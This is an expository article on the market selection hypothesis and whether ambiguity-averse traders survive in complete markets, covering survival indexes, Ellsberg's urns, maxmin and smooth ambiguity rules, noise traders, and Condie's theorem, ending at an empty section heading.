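# Market selection and the survival of ambiguity-averse traders

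## What market selection and ambiguity aversion are

The market selection hypothesis is the claim that trading moves wealth to the traders with the most accurate beliefs, so that their beliefs come to set prices. Since about 1950, economists have used it to justify models in which everyone behaves rationally. Irrational traders may exist, but competition should take away the wealth that lets them affect prices. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for bets with known odds over bets with unknown odds. An ambiguity-averse trader may have no false beliefs, but he does not settle on a single probability, so the hypothesis in its usual form does not cover him.

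### Where the hypothesis came from

The market selection argument began with firms. Critics of the standard theory objected that managers lacked the information and tools to calculate how to maximize profits. According to *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008), economists at Chicago replied that market forces favor the firms that act most like profit maximizers, whatever their managers have in mind. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) opens with a passage from Armen Alchian, who held in 1950 that realized profits decide which firms survive, regardless of the reasoning behind those profits. Stephen Enke went further in 1951, arguing that under active competition an economist could predict an industry's behavior as if every firm knew how to maximize its long-run profits. In the best-known version of the argument, from 1953, Milton Friedman said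 that a business that happens to behave like a maximizer prospers and expands, while one that does not loses resources until it needs outside support to survive. Many writers credit Friedman with the whole idea, but Blume and Easley elsewhere call that attribution incorrect.

Tjalling Koopmans argued in 1957 that if natural selection is the reason to believe in profit maximization, economists should postulate the selection itself, not the maximization that it implies "in certain circumstances." In a model that Blume and Easley published in 2002, firms invest out of retained earnings and only profit maximizers survive, yet the resulting economy is inefficient. Dutta and Radner found in 1999 that firms that maximize the expected discounted sum of their dividends almost surely fail in finite time, while firms that follow other rules have some chance of lasting forever. Assuming maximization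 would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about efficiency in the first model and about which firms survive in the second.

Paul Cootner and Eugene Fama applied the argument to asset prices. Cootner reasoned in 1964 that traders who consistently forecast better than average would accumulate wealth, so their forecasts would carry more and more weight in the market and bring the price closer to the true value. Fama added in 1965 that sophisticated traders, if there are enough of them, can recognize when a price is running above its intrinsic value and may prevent a bubble from forming. Neither modeled the process. Blume and Easley, who started on the problem in 1981 and coined the name "market selection hypothesis," modeled the redistribution of wealth directly, as Koopmans had asked.

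Beker (2023), in *The Market Selection Hypothesis*, gives a modern statement of the idea that is more careful than Cootner's. In this version, trading in financial markets shifts wealth between traders, and those whose beliefs are closest to the truth end up dominating. Prices then converge to the ones that would clear a market containing only these traders. If every trader's beliefs are wrong, the least wrong trader still comes to dominate, and prices remain wrong.

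The second qualification, and the most important here, is that Blume and Easley (2010), in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*, restrict the hypothesis to selection "among expected utility maximizers." An expected-utility trader assigns a single probability to each event, even if it is badly mistaken, and uses these probabilities to maximize expected utility. In their 2008 survey, Blume and Easley call this restriction unfortunate and its dominance in economics something of a historical anomaly.

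### The model economy

Most theorems in this literature concern one kind of imaginary economy. It has infinitely many periods, and in each period one of a finite number of states occurs, such as a wet or dry season. A finite number of traders live forever and consume a single good. Each trader receives an endowment of that good every period, and its size may depend on the state. The infinite lives are a useful idealization because they give selection unlimited time to operate.

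A trader chooses a plan, which lays down how much he will consume after every possible history of states. An expected-utility trader values a plan c by

U(c) = E [ Σₜ βᵗ u(cₜ) ],

where u is the utility of consumption in one period, β is his discount factor and E is the expectation by his own probabilities. The discount factor is the weight that he gives to next period's utility relative to today's. It lies between zero and one, and a higher one means more saving. Blume and Easley assume that each extra unit of consumption adds less utility than the one before, and that the value of an extra unit grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second assumption keeps a trader from ever planning to consume nothing in a state that he thinks possible. Ruin in these models is therefore a matter of limits: a trader's consumption can shrink toward zero, but it does not reach zero on any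 particular day.

Traders bet with one another through Arrow securities. An Arrow security pays one unit if a particular state occurs and nothing otherwise, so a "wet" security is a bet on rain. Any more complicated asset is equivalent to a bundle of Arrow securities, so traders can work out its price from theirs. Markets are complete when traders can bet on every observable state.

Aggregate risk is uncertainty about the total resources of the economy. Suppose one farmer's crop thrives in wet years and another's thrives by the same amount in dry years. Each farmer faces risk, but the total harvest is constant, so both can secure a steady income by trading Arrow securities. If instead both crops fail in dry years, one farmer can insure the other, but trade cannot eliminate their combined loss. Whether there is aggregate risk determines which of several opposed theorems, discussed later, applies.

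It also determines what a correct price is. Blume and Easley show that if there is no aggregate risk and all traders share the same probabilities, the prices of the Arrow securities, scaled to sum to one, equal those probabilities. If everyone knows the chance of rain is 0.3, the wet security costs 0.3. With aggregate risk, the price also reflects scarcity, because a unit of grain is worth more in a famine than in a glut, so nobody can infer the probability from the price alone.

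Wealth moves between traders because they disagree. A trader who thinks rain is more likely than the price implies buys securities that pay if it rains, and a trader who thinks it less likely sells them. The weather then determines which of them gains. One season's result doesn't show who forecasts better, but over thousands of seasons the states occur at about their true frequencies, and the better forecaster comes out ahead if the traders are otherwise alike. Patience also matters, since a trader who saves more accumulates more. Blume and Easley combine accuracy and patience in a survival index, the log of the discount factor minus a measure of the error in beliefs.

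Guerdjikova and Sciubba (2012), in *Survival with Ambiguity*, separate uncertainty about which state will occur from ambiguity, which is uncertainty about which probability distribution governs the states. Traders can write a contract on whether it rains, but not on whether the chance of rain was 0.3 or 0.5, because nobody can verify that afterward. The paper's economy therefore has complete markets for states but none for distributions. The missing markets don't hurt expected-utility traders, who are indifferent to ambiguity. Ambiguity-averse traders want insurance against the less favorable distribution but cannot buy it.

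### Surviving, vanishing and dominating

Blume and Easley define survival on a single path, meaning one complete history of states. A trader vanishes on a path if his consumption converges to zero, and survives if it keeps returning to levels above some positive number. He dominates if everyone else vanishes. A survivor may still consume very little in many periods. Blume and Easley call survivors "negligible" if they consume a given share of the total infinitely often, but in a fraction of periods that shrinks to zero. Survival is therefore a weaker condition than influence on prices, and several theorems on ambiguity-averse traders depend on the difference.

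The definitions differ slightly between papers. Guerdjikova and Sciubba define vanishing by the lower limit of consumption, so a trader whose consumption repeatedly falls toward zero and recovers would, under a literal reading, both vanish and survive. Other authors track wealth. *Evolution and market behavior with endogenous investment rules*, for instance, defines dominance by relative wealth. In Blume and Easley's simplest example, the choice between consumption and wealth makes no difference, because every trader has logarithmic utility and the same discount factor, and consumes the fixed fraction 1 − β of his wealth each period. But in an economy that grows without bound, a trader could consume the same amount every year, and so survive by the consumption standard, while his share of total wealth shrank toward zero.

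The theorems also differ in the probability with which their results hold. Some hold almost surely, meaning on a set of paths with probability one. Others show only that a trader survives with positive probability, so he may still vanish on many paths.

### Ellsberg's urns

Economists call uncertainty "risk" when the probabilities are known and "ambiguity" when it is unclear which probabilities are right. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, used simple examples with colored balls to show why the difference matters.

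One example of ambiguity aversion involves two urns. The first holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The second holds 100 balls, red and black, in an undisclosed proportion. A person bets on the color of a ball drawn from one of the urns and wins $100 if he is right. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whether the bet is on red or on black. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn fits both preferences. Preferring the first urn for red implies that red has less than an even chance in the second, while preferring it for black implies that red has more than an even chance there.

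The second example uses one urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Given a choice between a bet that pays $100 if a red ball is drawn and one that pays $100 if a black ball is drawn, many people choose red, whose chance they know to be one third. When the choice is between $100 for "red or yellow" and $100 for "black or yellow," many choose "black or yellow," whose chance they know to be two thirds. The statistician Leonard Savage had built expected utility theory on postulates that include the sure-thing principle, under which a person's ranking of two bets must not change because of something the bets have in common. These choices violate the principle because the second pair of bets is the first pair with the same prize for yellow added to both.

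Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that these choices are not mistakes. In situations like these, he wrote, plenty of sensible people break Savage's postulates and have no desire to obey them. He stressed that their behavior is deliberate and follows a rule that can be written down. Whether it is rational is still disputed. The market selection hypothesis bears on that dispute, but it concerns what happens to the wealth of people who follow a rule of choice rather than whether the rule is reasonable.

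### The maxmin rule

A maxmin trader holds a set of probabilities and judges each plan by the one that makes it look worst. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, write the value of a plan f as

J(f) = min over P in C of E_P [ u(f) ],

where C is the set of probabilities and E_P is the expectation by one member of the set. The trader computes the expected utility of the plan under every probability in C, keeps the lowest figure, and then picks the plan whose lowest figure is highest. If C contains a single probability, the rule is ordinary expected utility.

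Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from conditions on choices, two of which are the most important. Certainty-independence, a weaker replacement for Savage's principle, requires that a person's ranking of two plans not change when he blends both, in the same proportion, with a plan whose payoff does not depend on the state. Uncertainty aversion requires that if he is indifferent between two plans, he likes a blend of them at least as well as either. Ellsberg's 90-ball urn shows why someone who dislikes ambiguity would value blending. A bet on black has an unknown chance of winning, and so does a bet on yellow. But a person who tosses a fair coin to decide which of the two colors to back wins with a chance of exactly one third, whatever the mixture in the urn, so blending the two bets cancels the ambiguity. The two conditions, together with some routine consistency requirements, hold if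 and only if the person chooses as though he had a set C and followed the maxmin rule.

### The smooth rule

A smooth ambiguity-averse trader is less extreme. He weighs several probability models and uses a concave function, φ (phi), to penalize plans whose value varies between them. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, give the rule as a double expectation:

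V(f) = Σₙ μₙ φ( E_πₙ [ u(f) ] ).

Here π₁, π₂ and so on are the models the trader takes seriously, and μₙ is the weight he puts on model n. He works out the plan's expected utility under each model, applies φ to each result, and takes the weighted average. Because φ is concave, a plan worth 0.5 under every model beats one worth 0.2 under one model and 0.8 under another when the two models have equal weight. If φ is a straight line, this penalty for variation across models disappears, and the trader behaves exactly like an expected-utility trader who has averaged his models into one.

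The bets on the 90-ball urn illustrate both rules. Let winning be worth 1 and losing 0. The maxmin trader's set contains every mixture, from no black balls to 60. The smooth trader considers only the two extremes, gives each a weight of one half, and uses the square root as φ. The table converts the smooth trader's value for each bet into the known chance of winning that he would accept in exchange.

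| Bet | Chance of winning | Maxmin value | Smooth value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Black | between 0 and 2/3 | 0 | 0.167 |
| Red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 | 0.333 | 0.622 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Both traders make Ellsberg's choices. The smooth trader's sum for the bet on black is ½√(2/3) + ½√0, or about 0.408, and squaring it to undo the root gives 0.167. He therefore treats an unknown chance that averages one in three like a known chance of one in six, while the maxmin trader treats it like a chance of zero.

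Klibanoff and colleagues describe the maxmin rule as the limit of their own rule as ambiguity aversion becomes infinite. Suppose the square root is replaced by φ(x) = −e^(−αx), where the single number α sets the strength of the aversion. The value of the same bet then approaches the maxmin limit as α rises. The bet on black is worth about 0.28 when α is 1, about 0.07 when α is 10, and less than 0.01 when α is 100.

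A market with many periods needs a version of the rule that runs through time. Guerdjikova and Sciubba take theirs from a second paper by Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, published in 2009. The value of a consumption plan c after a history h is

V(h) = u(c(h)) + β φ⁻¹[ Σₙ μₙ(h) φ( Σₛ πₙ(s | h) V(h, s) ) ].

Working from the inside out, the trader first averages the value of his position next period over the states s, separately for each model. He then applies φ, averages over the models with weights μₙ(h), and applies the inverse of φ to return to units of utility. Finally, he discounts by β and adds today's utility. The weights depend on the history because he updates them by Bayes' rule as he observes the states. Because φ applies to the value of the future, it can change how much he saves as well as how he bets.

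### How much ambiguity, and how much dislike of it

The main attraction of the smooth rule is that it separates how much ambiguity a trader perceives, which is described by the models and their weights, from how much he dislikes it, which is described by the curvature of φ. In the maxmin rule, the set C reflects both. If one trader acts on every mixture from 0 to 60 black balls and another only on mixtures from 20 to 40, an observer cannot tell from their choices whether the second has learned something about the urn or knows no more than the first and is less cautious. One can require C to contain exactly the probabilities that the information allows, but then, as Klibanoff and colleagues point out in a working version of their paper, every trader in the model has the same extreme attitude to ambiguity.

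This is a serious drawback for a study of survival. Guerdjikova and Sciubba observe that if a maxmin trader vanishes in a market with an expected-utility trader who knows the true probabilities, the cause could be the maxmin trader's aversion to ambiguity or merely his poorer information. They use the smooth rule so that both traders can have the same information and differ only in φ.

Klibanoff and colleagues derived the smooth rule partly from preferences over bets on which probability is correct, but such bets are hard to observe. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive it from preferences over ordinary bets alone. They study the case in which the decision maker believes that enough data would reveal the true model, which is reasonable when all the draws come from one urn but not when each comes from a new urn.

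In a market, the two rules lead to different trades as well as different valuations. Take an Arrow security that pays one unit if the ball is black, and a trader whose other resources do not depend on the color. An expected-utility trader who puts the chance of black at one third buys when the price is below one third and sells when it is above. The maxmin trader in the table does neither at any price between zero and two thirds, because he evaluates buying as if there were no black balls and selling as if there were 60. The smooth trader has no such range of prices. He too buys below one third and sells above it, because a very small position barely changes how his prospects differ between the models. But that difference widens as his position grows, so he stops at a smaller position than the expected-utility trader would.

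A trader who stays out of a bet cannot lose it, but he leaves the gains from mispriced securities to others, who can reinvest them for as long as the economy lasts. He also cannot always stay out. With aggregate risk, the economy's total output depends on the state, so a cautious trader must either bear some of the uncertainty he dislikes or pay someone else to bear it. An outsider who saw only his trades could often describe him as an expected-utility trader with a single probability, his effective beliefs. These may differ from the truth even when nothing he actually believes is false. Does he then lose his wealth in a competitive market merely because he refuses to act on a single probability?

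## The view that markets reward accurate beliefs

The theorems about ambiguity-averse traders build on older results about expected-utility traders who disagree. If an ambiguity-averse trader chooses as though he held slightly wrong probabilities, he ends up the same way as an expected-utility trader who really holds them. According to the older results, if markets are complete and the economy's resources are bounded, a trader whose beliefs stay wrong by any amount vanishes, meaning that he eventually loses almost everything, when he competes with an equally patient trader whose beliefs are right.

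### A market with two states

Blume and Easley illustrate selection with a simple economy of traders with logarithmic utility, who all consume the same fraction of their wealth each period and invest the rest. One of two states, A or B, occurs each period. The draws are independent, and the probability of A is constant. Trader i believes this probability is pᵢ. His best plan is to put a fraction pᵢ of his investment into the Arrow security for A and the rest into the one for B, whatever the prices are.

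If rᵢ is trader i's share of total wealth, and the prices of the two securities are scaled to sum to one, the price of the A security is

q = Σᵢ rᵢ pᵢ.

The price q is the average belief, weighted by wealth. Trader i's share of wealth changes from rᵢ to rᵢpᵢ/q if A occurs, and to rᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/(1 − q) if B occurs.

These are also the formulas of Bayes' rule. A statistician who doesn't know the probability of A could consider several candidates, p₁, p₂ and so on, and give candidate i the weight rᵢ. Her forecast for A is then Σᵢ rᵢpᵢ. When A occurs, she multiplies each weight by pᵢ and divides by her forecast. Her weights therefore match the traders' wealth shares in every period, and her forecast matches the price. Blume and Easley conclude that the market is a Bayesian learner, even though no trader in this example ever changes his beliefs.

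Suppose the true probability of A is 0.6, and two traders start with equal wealth. One believes 0.6 and the other believes 0.5, so the price of the A security is 0.55. If A occurs, the accurate trader's share of wealth rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.6/0.55, or about 0.545, and the price rises to about 0.555. If B occurs, his share falls to about 0.444 and the price falls to about 0.544. A statistician who began with equal weights on 0.6 and 0.5 would revise those weights in the same way.

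The log of the ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to the mistaken trader's rises by log(0.6/0.5), or 0.182, whenever A occurs, and falls by 0.223 whenever B occurs. Since A occurs 60 percent of the time, the average change is 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223, or about 0.020 per period. The log of 100 is about 4.6, so at this rate the ratio grows by a factor of 100 in about 230 periods. The table shows the wealth ratio and the price if A has occurred in exactly 60 percent of the periods. It also shows the chance that the mistaken trader is richer through luck.

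| Periods | Wealth ratio | Price of A | Chance that the mistaken trader is richer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.7 | 0.573 | 23% |
| 100 | 7.5 | 0.588 | 18% |
| 230 | 103 | 0.599 | 6% |
| 500 | about 24,000 | 0.600 | 1% |

How fast this happens depends on how often people bet. If they bet once per trading day, 230 periods take less than a year, but if they bet once a year, the same number takes more than two centuries. In the yearly case, the mistaken trader still has nearly a one in five chance of being ahead after 100 years.

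### Betting one's beliefs

A trader who divides his investment in proportion to the true probabilities follows the Kelly rule, which J. L. Kelly described in 1956. For a gambler who bets repeatedly at fixed odds, this rule maximizes the expected log of his return and so the long-run growth rate of his wealth. Asset markets do not offer fixed odds, because prices depend on what everyone buys. Even so, Blume and Easley proved in 1992 that if all traders save at the same rate, the one who follows the Kelly rule eventually holds all the wealth, and prices settle where they would be if he were the only trader.

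The same 1992 paper revealed a problem for the selection hypothesis. If nobody follows the Kelly rule, the traders who prosper most need not be the ones who predict best, according to the summary in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions* (Sandroni, 2000). A trader who knows the true probabilities can still choose a portfolio that grows slowly because of his attitude to risk. Economists measure that attitude by the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, which equals one for logarithmic utility and is lower for traders who tolerate more risk.

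Suppose a logarithmic trader holds nearly all the wealth and believes A has probability 0.55, so the price of the A security is close to 0.55. The true probability is 0.6, and a newcomer with little money knows this. The newcomer's γ is one third, so he bets aggressively and puts 69 percent of his investment on A. If he saved the same fraction of his wealth as the logarithmic trader, his log-wealth would fall behind by about 0.014 per period, and he would vanish despite having the correct belief.

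In Sandroni's theorem, traders choose how much they save, which changes the outcome. The newcomer sees favorable odds, so he saves about 3 percent more each period than the logarithmic trader. This adds about 0.030 to the growth of his log-wealth, for an overall gain of about 0.015 per period. Other values of γ change his portfolio and savings rate, but the net gain in this example is always 0.0051 divided by γ, which is positive. Sandroni proved that among traders who share a discount factor and choose their own savings, those who predict accurately prosper most and drive out the rest. His economy follows Robert Lucas's model, in which the assets are "trees" that yield consumption goods. Blume and Easley extended the result in 2006 to every equilibrium with complete markets and bounded resources.

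Some of this literature compares investment rules without modelling preferences. Amir, Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé assumed in 2005 that all traders consume the same fraction of their wealth and follow rules that ignore current prices. Under these assumptions, a trader who divides his wealth among assets in proportion to their expected relative payoffs drives out the others, as long as none of them ends up holding the same mix of assets as the market. Like the Kelly rule, this strategy needs correct probabilities but no particular attitude to risk.

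### The survival index

Blume and Easley derive their general result from the condition for an efficient allocation. With complete markets, trade continues until nobody can gain without someone else losing. Such an allocation maximizes a weighted sum of the traders' utilities, with a fixed weight λᵢ for each trader. It follows that after any history h of t periods,

λᵢ βᵢᵗ u′ᵢ(cᵢ(h)) Pᵢ(h) = η(h).

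Here u′ᵢ is trader i's marginal utility, meaning the value to him of a little more consumption, and Pᵢ(h) is the probability that he gave to the whole history at the start. The term η(h) measures how scarce the good is after that history, and it is the same for everyone. Dividing trader i's equation by trader 1's removes it:

u′ᵢ(cᵢ) / u′₁(c₁) = (λ₁/λᵢ) × (β₁/βᵢ)ᵗ × P₁(h)/Pᵢ(h).

A trader's marginal utility is high when he consumes little, so the left side measures how poor trader i is relative to trader 1. The right side shows that this depends on their starting positions, their patience, and how well each predicted what happened.

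If the draws are independent and the traders know it, Pᵢ(h) is a product with one factor for each period. By the law of large numbers, each state occurs in the long run with a frequency equal to its true probability p(s). Taking logs and dividing by t then gives

(1/t) log [ u′ᵢ(cᵢ) / u′₁(c₁) ] → k₁ − kᵢ,

where

kᵢ = log βᵢ − Σₛ p(s) log [ p(s)/pᵢ(s) ].

The sum is the relative entropy of trader i's beliefs, which is the average log-likelihood he loses per period by using them instead of the true probabilities. It is zero if his beliefs are correct, positive if they are not, and infinite if he assigns zero probability to a state that can occur. For the trader who believes 0.5 when the true probability is 0.6, it is the 0.020 calculated above. The whole expression kᵢ is the survival index.

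If k₁ is larger than kᵢ, the ratio of trader i's marginal utility to trader 1's grows exponentially. If the economy's total resources have an upper bound, so does trader 1's consumption, and his marginal utility cannot fall below some positive number. The ratio can then grow without limit only if trader i's marginal utility does, so trader i's consumption must shrink to zero. Therefore, every trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes with probability one.

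The index does not depend on the traders' utility functions. A trader's risk aversion influences what he buys and how much he saves. In a bounded economy, it cannot change whether his marginal utility eventually grows without bound, but it does affect how fast his consumption falls. If a vanishing trader has relative risk aversion γ and the surviving trader already consumes nearly everything, the vanishing trader's consumption shrinks at the rate (k₁ − kᵢ)/γ. With logarithmic utility and the error above, his consumption falls by a factor of 100 in about 230 periods. With γ = 4, this takes about 915 periods.

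The index can fail to identify the survivors if markets are incomplete or the economy grows without bound. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009), in *Market Selection*, found that the hypothesis holds if endowments or relative risk aversion is bounded, but cannot be extended much further.

Patience can compensate for error even within the theorem's assumptions. Suppose the trader who believes 0.5 has a discount factor of 0.98, and the trader who knows the truth is 0.6 has one of 0.96. The first trader's greater patience adds log(0.98/0.96), or 0.0206, to his index, and his error subtracts 0.0201. He therefore has the higher index, the accurate trader vanishes, and the price of the A security converges to 0.5. This happens very slowly because the indexes differ by only about 0.0005. The ratio of marginal utilities takes about 9,500 periods to grow by a factor of 100.

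Under the theorem, markets reward accuracy only when traders are equally patient. This is a serious qualification, because a gap of about 2 percent in discount factors is not unusual. Blume and Easley note that the market selection hypothesis can fail when beliefs and discount factors are correlated, because the most patient traders may have worse beliefs.

The same reasoning applies if the states are not independent. Suppose today's state repeats tomorrow with probability 0.8, so A and B each occur half the time but in long runs. A trader who gives each state an even chance every day has the overall frequencies right, but he still loses about 0.193 per period to a trader who knows about the runs, nearly ten times the loss in the first example. For such processes, Blume and Easley calculate the relative entropy of a trader's forecast separately after each state, then average the results,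 weighting them by how often each state occurs.

### When nobody is right

Selection alone cannot make prices more accurate than the best-informed trader's beliefs, and it can make them less accurate. Suppose again that the true probability is 0.6, and that two equally patient traders with equal wealth believe it is 0.5 and 0.7. Their errors cancel, so the price starts at 0.6. But the relative entropy is 0.0201 for the trader who believes 0.5 and 0.0226 for the trader who believes 0.7, so the trader who believes 0.5 eventually owns nearly all the wealth and the price moves from 0.6 to 0.5.

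Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, distinguish three ways in which a market can predict well. It can balance traders' opposite errors, select the best-informed traders, or let traders learn from prices what others know. In this setting, selection and balancing conflict. *The Market Organism* sets learning aside, but *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* adds some of it back by letting some traders' beliefs depend on the market consensus in a way that is not fully rational, and gives conditions under which the crowd's advantage then persists. Evidence that prices are accurate therefore does not establish that accurate traders survive, or the reverse.

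### When several traders tie

A trader with a lower index than someone else vanishes, but having the highest index doesn't guarantee survival if others share it. In the two-state market, equally patient traders who believe 0.5 and about 0.695 have the same relative entropy when the truth is 0.6. The log of their wealth ratio is then a random walk with no tendency to rise or fall. With logarithmic utility, each trader's share of wealth comes arbitrarily close to one infinitely often, so the price keeps returning close to both 0.5 and 0.695.

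With different discount factors, a patient trader with poor beliefs can tie with an impatient trader who has good ones. Blume and Easley show that if there are at least four states, the trader with better beliefs can vanish almost surely despite the tie. Each trader's beliefs correspond to a point whose coordinates are the log-odds he gives each state relative to one reference state. Surpluses and shortfalls in the observed frequencies of the states shift wealth toward traders whose points lie in the matching direction. With four states, these surpluses and shortfalls form a random walk in three dimensions, which eventually drifts away from its starting point for good. Whichever way it drifts, it favors someone at the edge of the group of points over someone in the interior, where a trader with moderate, accurate beliefs may be.

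Ties can also keep prices wrong. With four or more states, after some point prices may never again be close to the true probabilities, even if one of the survivors knows the truth. However, an exact tie between traders with different beliefs is a coincidence, since a small change in anyone's discount factor would break it. These cases mainly show that the theorem identifies who vanishes and implies much less about how wealth and prices behave among the survivors.

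### Traders who learn

The equation for the ratio of marginal utilities still applies when traders revise their beliefs, as real traders do, because Pᵢ(h) can be the probability that a Bayesian trader gave to the history h before he began to learn. A trader who learns the true process drives out an equally patient one who never does. Blume and Easley also find that some Bayesians vanish even though they learn the truth.

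Suppose a Bayesian has to estimate d unknown numbers, and his prior spreads smoothly over a range of values that includes the true ones. Under standard regularity conditions, the total log-likelihood that he loses while learning is approximately

(d/2) log t,

plus terms that stay stable as t increases. A trader with more parameters to estimate loses more. The difference grows without limit, so he vanishes in competition with an equally patient trader who has fewer.

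Suppose an economy has three states, two of which are equally likely. One trader knows that those two are equally likely and has only one probability to estimate. Another doesn't know this and has to estimate two, with the third following because they sum to one. Both learn the true probabilities, and the average loss per period falls to zero for each, so their survival indexes are the same. But after t periods, the second trader's total loss exceeds the first's by about ½ log t. With logarithmic utility, the ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's grows roughly in proportion to the square root of t. The number of periods has to increase by a factor of about 10,000 for this ratio to increase by a factor of 100.

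The open-minded trader is penalized for considering possibilities that turned out to be false, although he could not have known that in advance. This penalty is tiny compared with the penalty for a permanent error, and the trader with the narrower model wins only because that model contains the truth. A Bayesian whose models all exclude the truth keeps making errors, and he normally loses at a constant rate to someone who has learned the truth.

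### The noise-trader challenge

Some economists doubted that traders with wrong beliefs would disappear. Fischer Black used the term "noise traders" for people who mistake worthless signals for information and trade on them. In 1990 and 1991, J. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann argued that such traders can earn more than rational investors and may come to dominate a market.

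*Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) models investors who buy assets when young and sell them when old. Two assets pay the same certain dividend, r. One is in unlimited supply and always costs one unit. The other is in fixed supply, so its price depends on what the next generation will pay. Noise traders misjudge its future price by a random amount that varies by generation. A sophisticated investor who sees that the asset is cheap still hesitates to buy much of it, because noise traders may be even more pessimistic when he has to sell. Noise traders therefore make an otherwise riskless asset risky, which can push its price below its fundamental value and raise its expected return.

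If noise traders are optimistic on average, they hold more of this asset and collect more of that return. Their expected return exceeds that of sophisticated investors by

m − (1 + r)²(m² + v) / (2anv),

where m is their average overestimate of the price, v is the variance of their errors, n is their share of the population and a is every investor's absolute risk aversion. The first m reflects their larger holdings. The m² reflects the fact that their optimism raises the price they pay. The v in the numerator is the cost of bad timing, since they buy most when other noise traders are also buying. The v in the denominator works in their favor, because more erratic beliefs make it riskier to bet against them. The total is positive only if the noise traders are moderately optimistic and there are enough of them.

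De Long and colleagues did not claim to have proved that noise traders survive. Noise traders' higher return comes with so much risk that their expected utility, calculated with the true probabilities, is lower than that of sophisticated investors. De Long and colleagues also warn that noise traders' wealth might be high on average but almost certain to end up low. To study persistence, they assume that new investors imitate successful ones. If new investors copy whoever earned the higher return, noise traders need not die out, but if they copy whoever achieved the higher utility, noise traders lose their influence.

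In *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991) model noise traders who misjudge the variance of returns and do not affect prices. These traders can earn higher expected returns than rational investors with similar risk aversion. Although they take too much risk and consume more, the probability that they eventually hold a large share of total wealth is close to one.

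Blume and Easley object first that expected returns do not determine survival. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and a correct bet returns twice the stake. A Kelly bettor puts 60 percent of his money on heads and 40 percent on tails, for an expected return of 4 percent per toss. A noise trader who believes the chance of heads is 0.9 puts 90 percent on heads and 10 percent on tails, for an expected return of 16 percent. But the expected log of his return is −0.291, compared with +0.020 for the Kelly bettor, so in the long run his wealth shrinks by about 25 percent per toss while the Kelly bettor's grows by about 2 percent.

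Another objection is that the 1991 model takes prices as given, so noise traders and rational traders never really trade with each other. If noise traders came to own most of the market, prices would reflect their errors, and rational traders might profit by betting against them.

The 1991 paper also argues that noise traders can thrive as a group even though each individual is likely to fail, because a lucky few become extremely rich. Blume and Easley reply with an economy that has equal numbers of informed traders and noise traders, each betting on his own coin. The noise traders' success as a group then depends on whether the number of traders or the number of periods goes to infinity first. For a fixed number of tosses, adding more traders brings each group's average wealth closer to its expected value. After 100 tosses with the bets above, and ignoring consumption, that value is about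 50 times the starting wealth for the Kelly bettors and about 2.8 million times for the noise traders. But most of the noise traders' expected wealth belongs to the fewer than one in ten trillion who see about 93 heads in 100 tosses.

Real economies have a finite number of traders. If we fix that number first and then let time pass, each noise trader's wealth becomes negligible relative to each informed trader's, and so does the noise traders' combined wealth. Blume and Easley call the opposite result a mathematical artifact.

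This reply defeats the group-survival argument, but it leaves two problems from the 1990 model unresolved. Sophisticated investors in that model have short horizons, and De Long and colleagues acknowledge that prices approach fundamental values as horizons lengthen. Blume and Easley's traders live forever, so they can wait for prices to recover. A fund manager whose clients judge him every quarter may not be able to. De Long and colleagues also point out that new noise traders may enter the market all the time. Blume and Easley's theorem assumes a fixed group of traders, so it implies that each mistaken trader loses his wealth to accurate ones, but not that a market with a steady supply of newcomers ever runs out of mistaken traders.

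## The view that ambiguity-averse traders lose their wealth or leave prices unchanged

A maxmin trader has no single belief to enter in his survival index. In *Living with ambiguity*, Condie (2008) therefore finds the one belief that would explain the trader's choices and assesses its accuracy. That belief is usually wrong, even when the trader's set of probabilities includes the truth. If the economy has lasting aggregate risk and some expected-utility trader knows the true probabilities, the maxmin trader vanishes.

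The result could undermine explanations in finance that rely on ambiguity aversion. Guerdjikova and Sciubba cite papers that use it to explain the equity premium (the high return on shares relative to safe bonds) and home bias (investors' reluctance to hold foreign assets). They argue that these explanations are robust only if ambiguity-averse investors have a lasting influence on prices.

### Condie's economy and theorem

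The economy has complete markets, bounded resources and infinitely many periods, as in Blume and Easley's theorem. Some traders maximize expected utility and others follow the maxmin rule. All have the same discount factor, which isolates the effect of ambiguity aversion. Souza da Silva (2011), in *On Asymptotic Behavior of Economies with Complete Markets*, restates Condie's theorem and proves a more general version. He assumes that every state always has a positive probability under both the true distribution and every distribution a trader considers.

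The maxmin rule has to run through time. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider worked out how in 2003, and in their version the value of a consumption plan c after a history h is

V(h) = u(c(h)) + β min over π in Π(h) of Σₛ π(s) V(h, s),

where Π(h) is the set of probabilities that the trader considers for next period's state. This is the recursive smooth rule with the worst case in place of the weighted average over models. Because he applies the same rule at every date, he never wants to abandon a plan that he made earlier.

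The theorem needs two further conditions. The first is the "strict minimum consensus property." In Souza da Silva's version, it requires that from some date on the trader's set contain the truth and every probability within a fixed distance of it, so the set never shrinks to the truth alone. The second is that aggregate risk lasts, meaning that the difference in total resources between states does not shrink to zero. *Living with ambiguity* proves that under these conditions, if the market includes an expected-utility trader with correct beliefs, the maxmin trader vanishes almost surely.

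### Effective beliefs

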